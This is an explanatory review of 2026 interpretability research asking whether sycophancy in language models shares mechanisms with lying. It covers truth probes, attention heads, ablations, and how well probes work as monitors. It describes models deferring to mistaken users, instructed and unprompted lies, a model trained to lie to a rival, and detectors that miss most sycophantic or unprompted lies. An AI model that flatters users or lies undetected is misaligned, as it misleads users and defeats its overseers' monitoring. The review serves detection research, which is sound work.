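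The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which multiplies the odds by about 0.93. Both effects were larger on questions where the model was already confident of the correct answer, and very small where it initially favoured the wrong one. The domain-specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but raised the wrong one more.

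The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one. The researchers suggest that the general direction hurts because it mixes factual truth with whatever varies in sycophancy. This fits the idea that the sycophancy probe detects something other than whether an answer is true, such as a conflict between what the user wants and what the model would otherwise have said.

But the steering experiment used plain questions with no user to agree with, so it can't show whether removing the sycophancy direction would stop a model from giving in to a user. The effects were also too small to reliably change the model's answers.

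### What would an AUROC of 0.55 mean for a monitor?

Suppose a developer uses a probe trained on other falsehoods to monitor 1,000 replies like those in Ying and colleagues' test. At a sycophancy rate of 8.5%, 85 replies are sycophantic and 915 are not. The developer sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of the honest replies, which is about 9 false alarms.

AUROC doesn't determine the hit rate at a given threshold, but it does if the scores of honest and sycophantic replies follow two bell curves of the same width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is then

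d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For 0.55, d is about 0.18, so the curves almost coincide. At a 1% false-alarm rate the probe would catch 1.6% of the sycophantic replies, or about one of the 85.

The monitor would flag about ten replies, one of them sycophantic, which is only slightly better than flagging ten at random. A reply it didn't flag would still have about an 8.45% chance of being sycophantic, compared with 8.5% before monitoring. A looser threshold doesn't help much. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the monitor would catch about 11 of the 85 sycophantic replies and raise 92 false alarms.

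For comparison, Bajwa and Poesio measured hit rates directly for a probe that they trained on sycophancy, at the same 1% false-alarm rate. It caught 86.2% of sycophantic answers about familiar kinds of fact, and 20.0% of those about arithmetic. Applying those rates to the same 1,000 replies gives:

| Probe | AUROC | Caught, of 85 | False alarms, of 915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on other truth types | 0.55 | 1 | 9 |
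| Trained on sycophancy, familiar facts | 0.976 | 73 | 9 |
| Trained on sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.879 | 17 | 9 |

The last two rows come from a smaller model and much simpler questions, so they show only what training on sycophancy can achieve in favourable conditions. In the arithmetic row, the detector misses four in five sycophantic answers despite an AUROC of 0.879.

### Other tests from 2026

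Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes for deception on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using paired instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the deception probes only on deception and the sycophancy probes only on sycophancy. Most of the deception probes scored above 0.95 on a set where, as in the training data, the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the prompt. None scored above 0.706 on role-playing scripts, where honest and deceptive answers are worded differently. A probe that does poorly on a different style of lie would probably do poorly on sycophancy too. The deception signal was clearest at layer 12 of 32 and the sycophancy signal at layer 19, so a fair transfer test would have to try several layers.

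Wu and Wei have nearly ideal data for a transfer test. They built their truth and sycophancy datasets from the same facts and trained separate probes on each. In the sycophancy pairs, though, only the user's claim varies, and the larger of their two kinds of probe scores every token in the conversation, so it could do well just by detecting that the user said something false. Transfer from truth to sycophancy in this data would be evidence about the model's reply only if it came from the reply alone.

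*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) tested probes across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, using Llama 3.2-3B, a small model. Probes trained on the model's raw activations transferred unevenly between datasets. The researchers then had the model answer questions as harmful personas, such as a spin doctor and a yes-man, and as harmless ones, such as a whistleblower and a critic. They averaged the activations for each persona and used principal component analysis to find the three directions along which the personas differed most. Probes that used only these three directions transferred better for many pairs of datasets, and improved most where the raw-activation probes had done worst.

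This suggests that deception and sycophancy have something in common that ordinary probes miss. But the yes-man, the flatterer and three similar characters helped to define the directions, so the directions already reflected sycophancy in some form. Three of the five sycophancy datasets test whether a model validates users, is indirect or accepts their framing, none of which requires a false statement. The sycophancy test sets also had only 22 to 40 examples each.

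Detectors seem to struggle more generally with falsehoods that the model wasn't told to produce. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one, measured on a mix of instructed and unprompted lies. The scores were between 0.90 and 1.00 on the instructed lies alone, but between 0.53 and 0.72 on the unprompted ones. At the threshold used, the detector flagged only 9% of the unprompted lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger. The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Still, sycophantic answers are also unprompted, as were the trained-in lies that defeated most of the detectors tested by Cooney and colleagues. Some of the failure on sycophancy may therefore come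 from the lack of an instruction to lie, rather than from anything to do with the user.

Pandey ran the test in the opposite direction, training a probe on sycophancy data and testing it on lies. The training data were 100 cases in which the user's opinion about a trivia question was wrong and 100 in which it was right. The test data were 100 false and 100 true statements about other trivia questions. The training labels record whether the user is wrong, whereas the labels in Ying and colleagues' data record whether the model changed its answer. Pandey's probe could therefore learn to recognise a false claim by the user, which the model might go on to correct. If the probe transfers to lies, that is evidence that the model represents both kinds of falsehood similarly, but it doesn't show what happens when the model gives in to the user.

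## Do sycophancy and lying use the same attention heads?

The probe was a small part of Pandey's April 2026 study, which is mostly about attention heads. The study covers twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft, plus a retrained version of one of them. In each model, Pandey ranked the heads by how strongly they respond to a user's mistake and to a false statement, and in seven models also to an instruction to lie. Mostly the same heads rank highest for a user's mistake and for a false statement. The overlap with an instruction to lie, the comparison that bears on whether sycophancy resembles lying, is smaller in most models.

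### The three contrasts

Pandey took trivia questions that came with a right and a wrong answer, and built pairs of prompts from them. With the question about Australia's capital, the pairs would look like this:

| Contrast | First prompt | Matching prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user believes the answer is Sydney and asks "Am I correct?" | The user believes the answer is Canberra and asks the same |
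| Factual falsehood | The model must say whether a statement giving Sydney as the answer is true or false | The same, with Canberra |
| Instructed lying | A "dishonest assistant" must lie and assert that the answer is Sydney | An "honest assistant" must answer the question truthfully |

Pandey calls the second contrast "factual lying", but "factual falsehood" is a better name because the contrast involves no lying. Marks and Tegmark used the same construction for their truth probes.

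Each contrast used 200 pairs of prompts. The sycophancy and falsehood pairs came from different questions, so a head couldn't rank high on both lists just because it responds to a particular topic, such as Australia. Pandey always read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply.

### Counting the shared heads

Pandey scored each head by how much the vector it writes at that last token differs between the two prompts of a contrast:

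w = ‖W_O (v̄⁺ − v̄⁻)‖

Here v̄⁺ is the average information the head gathers on the first kind of prompt, and v̄⁻ is the same average for the matching prompts. W_O is the matrix that converts this information into the head's output, and the double bars mean the length of the resulting vector. A head scores zero if its output is the same whether the user says Sydney or Canberra.

Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 208 heads. Pandey compared the top √N heads on each list, rounded up, which makes 15 here. If the two lists were unrelated, the expected number of heads on both would be

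15 × 15 / 208 ≈ 1.1.

The top 15 for sycophancy and the top 15 for factual falsehood had 13 heads in common, or 87%.

Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% in Microsoft's Phi-4 to 87%, with a median of 67%. Heads that matter for any task may cluster in the same layers, which would inflate the overlap, so Pandey shuffled the heads within each layer of eight models. The shuffled lists almost never overlapped as much as the real ones (p < 0.0001). A second set of trivia questions gave the same overlap of 13 of 15 heads for Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen2.5-32B, the sycophancy and falsehood rankings correlated at 0.85, about as high as the noise in the data allowed, since rankings made from two halves of the data correlated at 0.87.

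The comparison with instructed lying covers seven models:

| Model | Heads on each list | Shared with falsehood | Shared with instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

Across the seven models, the shared fraction for instructed lying ranges from 25% to 74%, with a median of 36%. The median for factual falsehood is 72%.

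Even six heads out of 15 is well above the one expected by chance, but some heads respond to almost any difference between prompts, so exceeding chance is not a demanding test. Pandey checked for this by replacing the falsehood contrast for Gemma-2-2B with a task that involves no judgment of correctness, and the overlap with sycophancy fell from 13 heads to 5. Unrelated tasks, such as classifying sentiment or topic, gave overlaps of 4 to 7 times chance. The overlap for instructed lying was 5.5 times chance in Gemma-2-2B and 7.0 times in Gemma-2-9B, about what an unrelated task would produce. It was far higher in Qwen3-8B (24.9 times) and Mixtral (20.0 times), though the ratios are only roughly comparable between models because they grow with the number of heads.

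Pandey attributes the lowest fractions, in Gemma-2-9B and Phi-4, to where the cut-off falls, because the rankings of all the heads in the seven models correlate at 0.73 to 0.93. But a correlation over all heads includes hundreds that hardly matter, and a head that writes long vectors may rank high for any contrast. Pandey found an extreme case of this in Gemma-3-27B, a model outside the main twelve. Heads in its first layer write vectors about 100 times longer than those in other layers. Of the top 15 heads for sycophancy, 8 were also in the top 15 for falsehood, but what they wrote for the two had almost nothing in common.

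### Do the shared heads write the same thing?

The score w measures the length of a difference but not its direction. A head could therefore rank at the top of both lists even if what it writes when a user is wrong is unrelated to what it writes when a statement is false. To check this, Pandey computed the cosine between what a head writes for sycophancy and what it writes for falsehood, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

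The average cosine over the top 20 heads was 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.43 and 0.56 in five other models. In each of those five, at least one of the 20 heads had a negative cosine, meaning it wrote in roughly opposing directions for the two contrasts. Pandey's claim is therefore about the set of heads as a whole. The cosines compare sycophancy only with factual falsehood, not with instructed lying.

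Pandey made a finer comparison using *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 features. Pandey took the 100 features that best distinguished the prompts in each contrast and found 41 on both the sycophancy and falsehood lists, compared with 0.15 expected by chance.

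The most useful control in the study is the same analysis applied to positive and negative movie reviews. The top 100 features for sentiment included 24 of the top 100 for sycophancy and 32 of the top 100 for falsehood. Whether a review is positive has nothing to do with whether a user is wrong about Australia, so more than half of the 41 may come from something the model does whenever it evaluates a text. Pandey accepts this and calls the shared part "evaluation-general", with an emphasis on factual correctness.

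Pandey also checked which next words the shared direction makes more likely. In Gemma, one end favours words such as "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other end favours "yup", "yep" and "agreed". Words of the first kind fit both rejecting a user's claim and calling a statement false. The shared heads may therefore signal that the model is about to give a negative answer, rather than anything specific to sycophancy or dishonesty.

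### Path patching

Two behaviours can use the same heads but connect them differently. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, found that different tasks shared many more components than connections in Gemma-3-12B.

Pandey compared connections using path patching, which resembles Marks and Tegmark's replacement of activations but changes only one connection at a time. The model runs on the prompt in which the user says Sydney, while a single connection, say from head A to head B, carries the value it had when the user said Canberra. The connection's effect is how far this moves the model's answer towards the one it gave for Canberra. Repeating this for every connection, including those from a head straight to the output, gives a list of effects for one contrast, which Pandey could correlate with the list for another.

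| Model | Sycophancy against falsehood | Comparisons involving instructed lying |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.993 over 275 connections | 0.973 with sycophancy, 0.996 with falsehood, over 216 connections |
| Phi-4 | 0.993 over 229 connections | 0.988 to 0.995 over 38 connections |

The 0.973 correlation between their connections is the study's best evidence that sycophancy and instructed lying share mechanisms. In that model, the two share only six of their top 15 heads, so their connections match far more closely than their head rankings.

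However, a few connections with very large effects can push a correlation close to 1 whatever the rest do, and connections from late heads to the output are likely to matter for almost any answer. The effects also measure how much a connection matters, not what it carries, so a connection that carries "the user is wrong" and one that carries "the instruction is to lie" could change the answer by the same amount. Pandey compared the contrasts connection by connection only in these two models, because tracing the links between heads takes too much computing power at 70 billion parameters.

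Pandey also patched connections starting from the shared heads and from other heads, and compared how much of the gap between the two prompts each restored. For instructed lying, the shared heads restored 540 times as much of the gap in Phi-4 and 88 times as much in Gemma-2-2B. In the other models the ratio was between 3.6 and 11, so much of the effect there ran through heads outside the shared set.

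*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) proposes a stricter test of whether two tasks use the same mechanism. The test keeps only the connections that matter for one task, disables the rest, and checks whether the model can still do the other task. Most pairs of tasks scored near zero. Pandey's correlations are a different test, but they make it more likely that sycophancy and instructed lying would pass this one.

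### Disabling the shared heads

Pandey also intervened on the model in three ways. Zeroing sets a head's output to zero. Average-replacement, or mean-ablation, swaps the output for its average over many prompts, so the head still makes its usual contribution but carries no information about the current prompt. Projection ablation removes the sycophancy direction from the residual stream without changing the heads.

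| Model | Intervention | Agreement with users who are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Zeroing the 13 shared heads | From 28% to 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | Zeroing the 25 shared heads | Down 61 points from 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Removing the direction | From 10.5% to 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Removing the direction | Up 27 points from 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Removing the direction | Up 10.5 points from 39% |
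| Llama-3.1-70B | Average-replacement of 57 heads | Up 3.5 points, no clear effect |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Average-replacement of 51 heads | Up 3 points, no clear effect |

The first row shows the main result. Without these heads, Gemma-2-2B gave in to users far more often, while its accuracy at judging statements true or false went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference and not knowledge.

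This result is some evidence against the idea that the model detects falsehood in these heads, since zeroing them should then have made it worse at judging statements. More likely, the model computes elsewhere that Sydney is wrong, and the heads carry this information to where the reply begins. Pandey also observes that the top shared heads in Gemma attend to the same places, such as punctuation, whether the user is right or wrong. This supports the same explanation, because the information about correctness must already be in those places when the heads read it.

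The second row shows the opposite effect. Qwen3-8B agreed with every mistaken user before the intervention, and zeroing its shared heads made it agree much less. Shared heads seem to reduce agreement in one model and increase it in another. Pandey reports that the model's accuracy stayed at 50%, but guessing would give the same score on a balanced set of true and false statements, so we can't tell from this result whether the model kept its knowledge.

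In Llama-3.1-70B, average-replacement of the shared heads had no effect that Pandey could distinguish from that of doing the same to random heads. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 17. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, because the 57 heads are about 1% of the model's 5,120 and other components can compensate for them. That is plausible, since removing the direction did have an effect. But it would mean that the shared heads are only some of the components that carry the signal in large models. It would also make the test one-sided, because the result at 2 billion parameters would count in favour of the shared heads but the result at 70 billion wouldn't count against them.

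In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shared heads shifted the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing 6.4 times as much as zeroing random heads with output weights of the same size. In Mistral-7B, the factor was only 1.5.

In another experiment, Pandey disabled every attention head and then restored the shared ones, starting with the most important. With just one of its 1,600 heads restored, Phi-4 agreed with 41% of mistaken users. Pandey counts this as evidence that the head is sufficient for sycophancy. But the intact model agreed with only 1%, so the experiment didn't reproduce its ordinary behaviour. A model with almost no working attention can also hardly process its prompt.

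In Mistral-7B, removing the sycophancy direction increased the model's response to false statements by 11%, and removing the falsehood direction reduced sycophancy by 14%. If the falsehood direction signalled that the user is wrong, removing it should have made the model agree more often.

Attention heads are one of several parts of a language model that shape its reply, and they may not be the main place to look. Each layer also has a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each position separately. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* traces sycophancy in ten of eleven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to the strongest patterns in a single MLP weight matrix. In Qwen2.5-72B, Pandey found late MLPs that strongly changed whether the model agreed with the user but barely changed what the shared heads contributed.

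### What the sycophancy label records

The head rankings share a weakness with Pandey's probe. Prompts are labeled sycophantic whenever the user is wrong, even if the model goes on to correct the user. Some models do so on nearly all of these prompts. Phi-4 agreed with about 1% of mistaken users and Llama-3.3-70B with 3.5%. For those models, the labels mainly separate prompts where the model is about to say "no, it's Canberra" from prompts where it is about to say "yes".

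Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) briefly make this objection in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They write that the heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion", because Pandey found them by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions. If so, the large overlap with factual falsehood is unsurprising. In both contrasts the model judges right and wrong answers, so a head that responds to wrong answers will rank high in both even if it plays no part in sycophancy.

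The instructed-lying contrast has a different weakness. Its two prompts give the model different roles and tasks, and only the lying prompt contains an answer. A head could rank high by responding to any of these differences. Pandey used a single template, and Natarajan and colleagues' results with paired instructions suggest how much the wording can matter.

The simplest explanation for the overlap is that the model detects a wrong answer in the text in all three cases. Showing that the model knowingly says something false would also require evidence that the signal is present when it gives in to the user. Averages dominated by cases where the model corrects the user can't provide that evidence.

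Qwen3-8B comes closest to the right comparison because it agreed with every mistaken user. Its sycophancy contrast is therefore between false and honest agreement, with the same upcoming "yes" in both. In this model, the top heads for sycophancy overlap equally with those for instructed lying and those for factual falsehood, 25 of 34 in each case. Pandey's probe, trained on the model's sycophancy prompts, also separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.85. However, Qwen3-8B's own verdicts on true and false statements were at chance, so its behaviour gives no evidence that it knew the answers. It is also only one model, and the one where zeroing the heads had the opposite effect.

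Ranking heads by their effect instead of their output also gives less uniform results. In three small models, Pandey replaced one head's output at a time on the wrong-answer prompt with its output on the right-answer prompt, and ranked the heads by how far this moved the model's answer. The sycophancy and falsehood rankings shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, where ranking by output had found 21 of 32 shared.

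### Heads behind answers that actually changed

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem with the label by keeping only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after a user stated a wrong opinion. They used multiple-choice science questions and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The researchers compared each plain question with two altered versions. In one, the user says they believe the answer is (B), and the model switches from (D) to (B). In the other, the user gives no opinion, but the labels of the two options are swapped, so the model correctly answers (B). The researchers then replaced the output of individual heads in the altered versions with their output on the plain question. A head whose replacement moves the answer back in both versions probably helps retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give, while one whose replacement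 matters only in the first probably carries the user's opinion.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that mattered in one version also tended to matter in the other from layer 17 on (r = 0.85). Several layers earlier, the researchers found heads that mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. A classifier could identify the user's wrong answer from these early heads' output, but not reliably the right answer. Disabling a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on the plain questions. In the other two models, information about the user's opinion was spread over more heads. When the researchers repeated the search on open-ended trivia questions, 8 of the top 10 early heads were the same.

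Disabling Chen and colleagues' heads made models less sycophantic, while zeroing Pandey's heads made Gemma-2-2B more so. The two studies probably found different kinds of heads, which can exist in the same model. Chen's bring in the user's claim, and Pandey's register that the claim is wrong. Only Pandey's have been shown to overlap with the heads used in lying.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, also selected heads by their effect on answers that had changed. They reset each head to its output on the prompt without the hint, then ranked the heads by how many changed answers this reversed. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, resetting the top eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the changes in new cases, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads.

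Only some of these changes were sycophantic. The researchers used four kinds of hint towards a wrong option:

- a user who suggests it;
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model;
- an irrelevant fact about that option;
- a worked example that gives the wrong answer to the same question.

The same few heads accounted for most of the behavior in all four cases, even though only the first involves a user's opinion. They seem to make the model follow hints in general. They played a modest role in sycophancy when the model wrote its own answer instead of choosing an option.

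Pandey's instruction to lie also contains the wrong answer, so if heads that follow hints turned up for both sycophancy and this kind of instructed lying, the reason could be that both prompts name Sydney. A fairer test would have the model invent its own falsehood, as Pacchiardi and colleagues did.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) tested heads in layers 13 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B by zeroing them one at a time while the prompt asked for wrong answers. Very few of the 64 heads in those layers mattered for lying, among them head 23 in layer 13 and head 8 in layer 15. In the same model, Chen and colleagues found that the user's opinion begins to influence the answer at around layer 12, before the model retrieves its answer at layer 17. The heads for instructed lying and sycophancy are therefore in the same range of layers.

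A researcher could therefore test this directly by disabling the lying heads to see whether the model still gives in to mistaken users, then disabling the opinion heads to see whether it still lies when told to. If the two behaviours share a mechanism, disabling either set of heads should weaken both.

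## Why do the probe study and the attention-head study disagree?

Pandey found that mostly the same attention heads in Llama-3.3-70B respond to a user's mistake and to a false statement. In the same model, Ying and colleagues' truth probes did barely better than chance on sycophantic answers. Both results can be right because the two studies measured different things on different examples.

### How the designs differ

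| | Ying and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Positive case | The model drops its own answer for the user's | The user states a wrong answer |
| Negative case | The same user prefers the model's own answer, and the model keeps it | The user states the right answer |
| Did the model give in? | In every positive case | In 28% of positive cases for Gemma-2-2B, and all of them for Qwen3-8B |
| Words read | The model's reply, averaged | The last token of the prompt, before the reply |
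| Questions | Multiple-choice science and mathematics | Trivia with named answers |
| Layer of the probe | 33 of 80 in the main model | 85% of the way through |
| Models in the transfer tests | Llama and Qwen2.5, 3 to 70 billion parameters | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Direction of transfer | Both ways | From sycophancy to false statements only |
| Measure of similarity | Transfer and a weighted cosine | Shared heads, ordinary cosine and transfer |

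The most important difference between the studies seems to be how they define a positive case, but that can't be the whole explanation for their disagreement. Most of Pandey's positive cases for Gemma-2-2B are ones where the model would correct the user. In Ying and colleagues' pairs, the user contradicts the model's first answer in the sycophantic case and agrees with it in the honest one. A probe that detected "the user is wrong" would therefore separate these pairs too, if that signal were still present while the model replied. Perhaps the signal fades once the model starts to agree, or takes a different form when the answer is a letter such as (D) instead of a name such as Sydney.

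### Pandey's probe transfer

Pandey's probe, trained on sycophancy prompts, separated false trivia statements from true ones well in three of the four models tested.

| Model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | not reported |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.63 |

The statements are not lies, so the transfer shows only that the model represents a user's mistake and a false statement similarly before it replies. Pandey doesn't propose using the probe as a monitor. A monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9 and a low false-alarm rate.

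In the attention-head study, the transfer is from sycophancy to statements, while Ying and colleagues' main failure was in the opposite direction. This difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because their sycophancy probe also scored only 0.60 on definitional statements.

The choice of layer matters too. When Pandey read Gemma-2-2B at layer 14 instead of layer 22, the AUROC was 0.674. Ying and colleagues mainly used a layer about 41% of the way through the model, which they tuned for the five kinds of truth and not for sycophancy.

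The choice of model may also matter. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* tested transfer between factual sycophancy and sycophancy about opinions. The AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B, but by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. Pandey's successes came from Gemma, Qwen3 and Mistral models, while Ying and colleagues' failures came mainly from Llama. Those two studies' transfer tests had no model in common.

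### Do direction and word position matter?

Evidence from other kinds of deception suggests that both do. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios containing a fact that it might hide or misstate. Some prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. A probe trained on the uninstructed deception scored 0.999 on the instructed kind. The best score for a probe trained on instructed deception and tested on the uninstructed kind was 0.918.

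One possible reason is that a probe trained on instructed deception can rely on the instruction itself. Uninstructed deception offers fewer shortcuts like this, so a probe trained on it has to rely on features that instructed deception is more likely to share. Luikham suggests a similar explanation and adds that a judge model labelled the uninstructed examples, which made their labels noisier and may have kept the probe from depending on one setting.

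Token position had a larger effect. Luikham's probe for uninstructed deception scored 0.981 on the model's reply but 0.604 at the last token of the prompt. The cosine similarity between the directions for instructed and uninstructed deception was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions over the reply, but close to zero at the last prompt token.

If sycophancy behaves in the same way, Pandey's reading position is poor for detecting that a model is about to say something false, but good for detecting a false claim by the user, which is already in the prompt. This supports the view that Pandey's probe responds to the user's claim rather than to the model's agreement with it.

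Some evidence also suggests that transfer from sycophancy to lying can work in Llama-3.3-70B, the model where it failed for Ying and colleagues. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had the model play sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and blunt ones, such as a critic and a skeptic. They subtracted the average activations of the blunt characters from those of the sycophantic ones. The resulting direction separated lies from honest answers with an average AUROC of 0.936 on five sets of examples, although no deceptive character contributed to it. On a sixth set, in which the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, the direction scored 0.167, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Because the model played the characters on instruction, the direction may also reflect an insincere manner of speaking,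 which a model needn't have when it gives in to a user about Sydney.

### Does Pandey's explanation hold?

Pandey attributes the earlier failure to training probes on all the activations. Such a probe fits whatever separates its training examples, including features specific to one task. Probes for two tasks can therefore be almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1, even if the tasks share a signal. Pandey argues that subtracting one average from the other keeps only the shared part.

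Some of Pandey's data fit this account. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 41 sparse-autoencoder features that sycophancy and falsehood share accounted for 24% of the length of a full sycophancy probe, compared with 13.5% expected by chance. Most of that probe therefore lay outside the shared part.

The rest of the evidence is less favourable. Pandey's main text attributes the AUROC of 0.83 to mean-difference probes, but the appendix describes a logistic regression on the full residual stream. If the appendix is correct, the result came from a kind of probe that should have failed. Mean-difference probes, which should have succeeded, had already failed when Ying and colleagues tested Marks and Tegmark's design on sycophantic answers.

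Overfitting may still explain a small part of the gap. As regularisation gets stronger, the weights of a logistic regression trained on balanced classes turn towards the mean difference. Stronger regularisation improved Ying and colleagues' probes on sycophancy, but only from about 0.55 to 0.62.

The cosine of 0.1 is weak evidence for another reason, which is that an ordinary cosine says little about whether two probes agree.

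### A better measure of similarity

The ordinary cosine treats all 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B's activations equally, but almost all the variation in Ying and colleagues' data lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can have very different weights along the other directions and still score examples almost identically, because the activations hardly vary along them.

Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine by how much the test data vary:

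cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb)).

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. This quantity, called a Mahalanobis cosine, equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples.

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is

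(1 × 1 − 3 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = −8/10 = −0.80,

so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Now suppose that the first number has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and they vary independently. The weighted cosine is

(100 × 1 × 1 − 1 × 3 × 3) / (100 + 9) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83.

Because the first number varies so much more, it largely determines both scores, and the probes rank most examples in a similar order.

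Across all pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. A probe trained on definitional statements reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, even though its ordinary cosine with the probe trained on empirical statements was close to zero. Pandey attributes the failure of transfer to a cosine of 0.1 between full probes, but a cosine that low can also occur when transfer is almost perfect.

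A follow-up paper explains why the fit is so close. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, show that both quantities depend on a single number s, the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes divided by the spread within each class. If the scores follow bell curves and a probe trained on the test domain separates the classes well, then

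AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell distribution. Both expressions flatten out as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. By these formulas, an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a weighted cosine of about 0.09, 0.83 to about 0.56 and 0.99 to about 0.85. R² stayed above 0.93 in every model, layer and subject area that the researchers tried, while for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06. It dropped to 0.79 when the reference was a mean-difference direction, the kind that Pandey uses.

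The weighted cosine describes the probe's failure on sycophancy well but doesn't explain it. It measures how closely the probe agrees with a second probe trained on the target data, in this case sycophantic answers. If the second probe is almost perfect, its scores are nearly the same as the correct labels, so a low weighted cosine mostly shows that the first probe's scores don't match the labels. Al Zami and colleagues point this out in their own test on lies from Llama-3.3-70B, where R² was 0.82 for the weighted cosine and 0.19 for the ordinary one. The simple correlation between a detector's scores and the labels did better than either, at 0.93.

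It could still improve on Pandey's comparison. Pandey's mean-difference directions for sycophancy and falsehood have ordinary cosines of 0.44 to 0.73 in the late layers of six models. Shuffling the labels often produced high cosines too, with 95th percentiles between 0.30 and 0.50. In Llama-3.1-8B, the real cosine was 0.44 and the 95th percentile for shuffled labels was 0.38. Shuffled labels should produce directions dominated by whatever varies most in the activations, so two such directions can be similar without any shared signal.

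### Three different claims

"Sycophancy and lying look alike" can mean that the same components respond to both, that the two vary along the same direction, or that a detector trained on one works on the other.

| Claim | Pandey | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same components | Strong support for a user's mistake and a false statement, weaker for instructed lying | Not tested |
| Same direction | Partial support for a user's mistake and a false statement | Evidence against, for sycophantic answers and true or false statements |
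| Same detector works | Support in three of four models, from sycophancy prompts to statements | Evidence against, in both directions |

None of these claims implies another. Pandey found that components can be shared without a shared direction. Many of the heads that respond to factual errors also respond, in all five models tested, when a user expresses an opinion on something with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. But the directions for the two cases are almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. A detector can also transfer without shared components. A probe reads the residual stream, which adds up the output of every component, so it gives the same score whichever heads wrote the signal.

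A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a working detector either. On the hazardous questions, Al Zami and colleagues' ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

Only the attention-head study includes instructed lying in the usual sense. Neither study trained a probe on a model's instructed lies and then tested it on answers where the same model gave in to a user.

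### An experiment that would settle it

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a controlled game to show that a probe's training data must be chosen carefully. The model learns a secret value, either 0 or 1, and is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for playing this way until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while one trained on both scored 1.000. With an ally, the true value is always the answer the task calls for, so training on those conversations alone can't determine which of the two the probe tracks.

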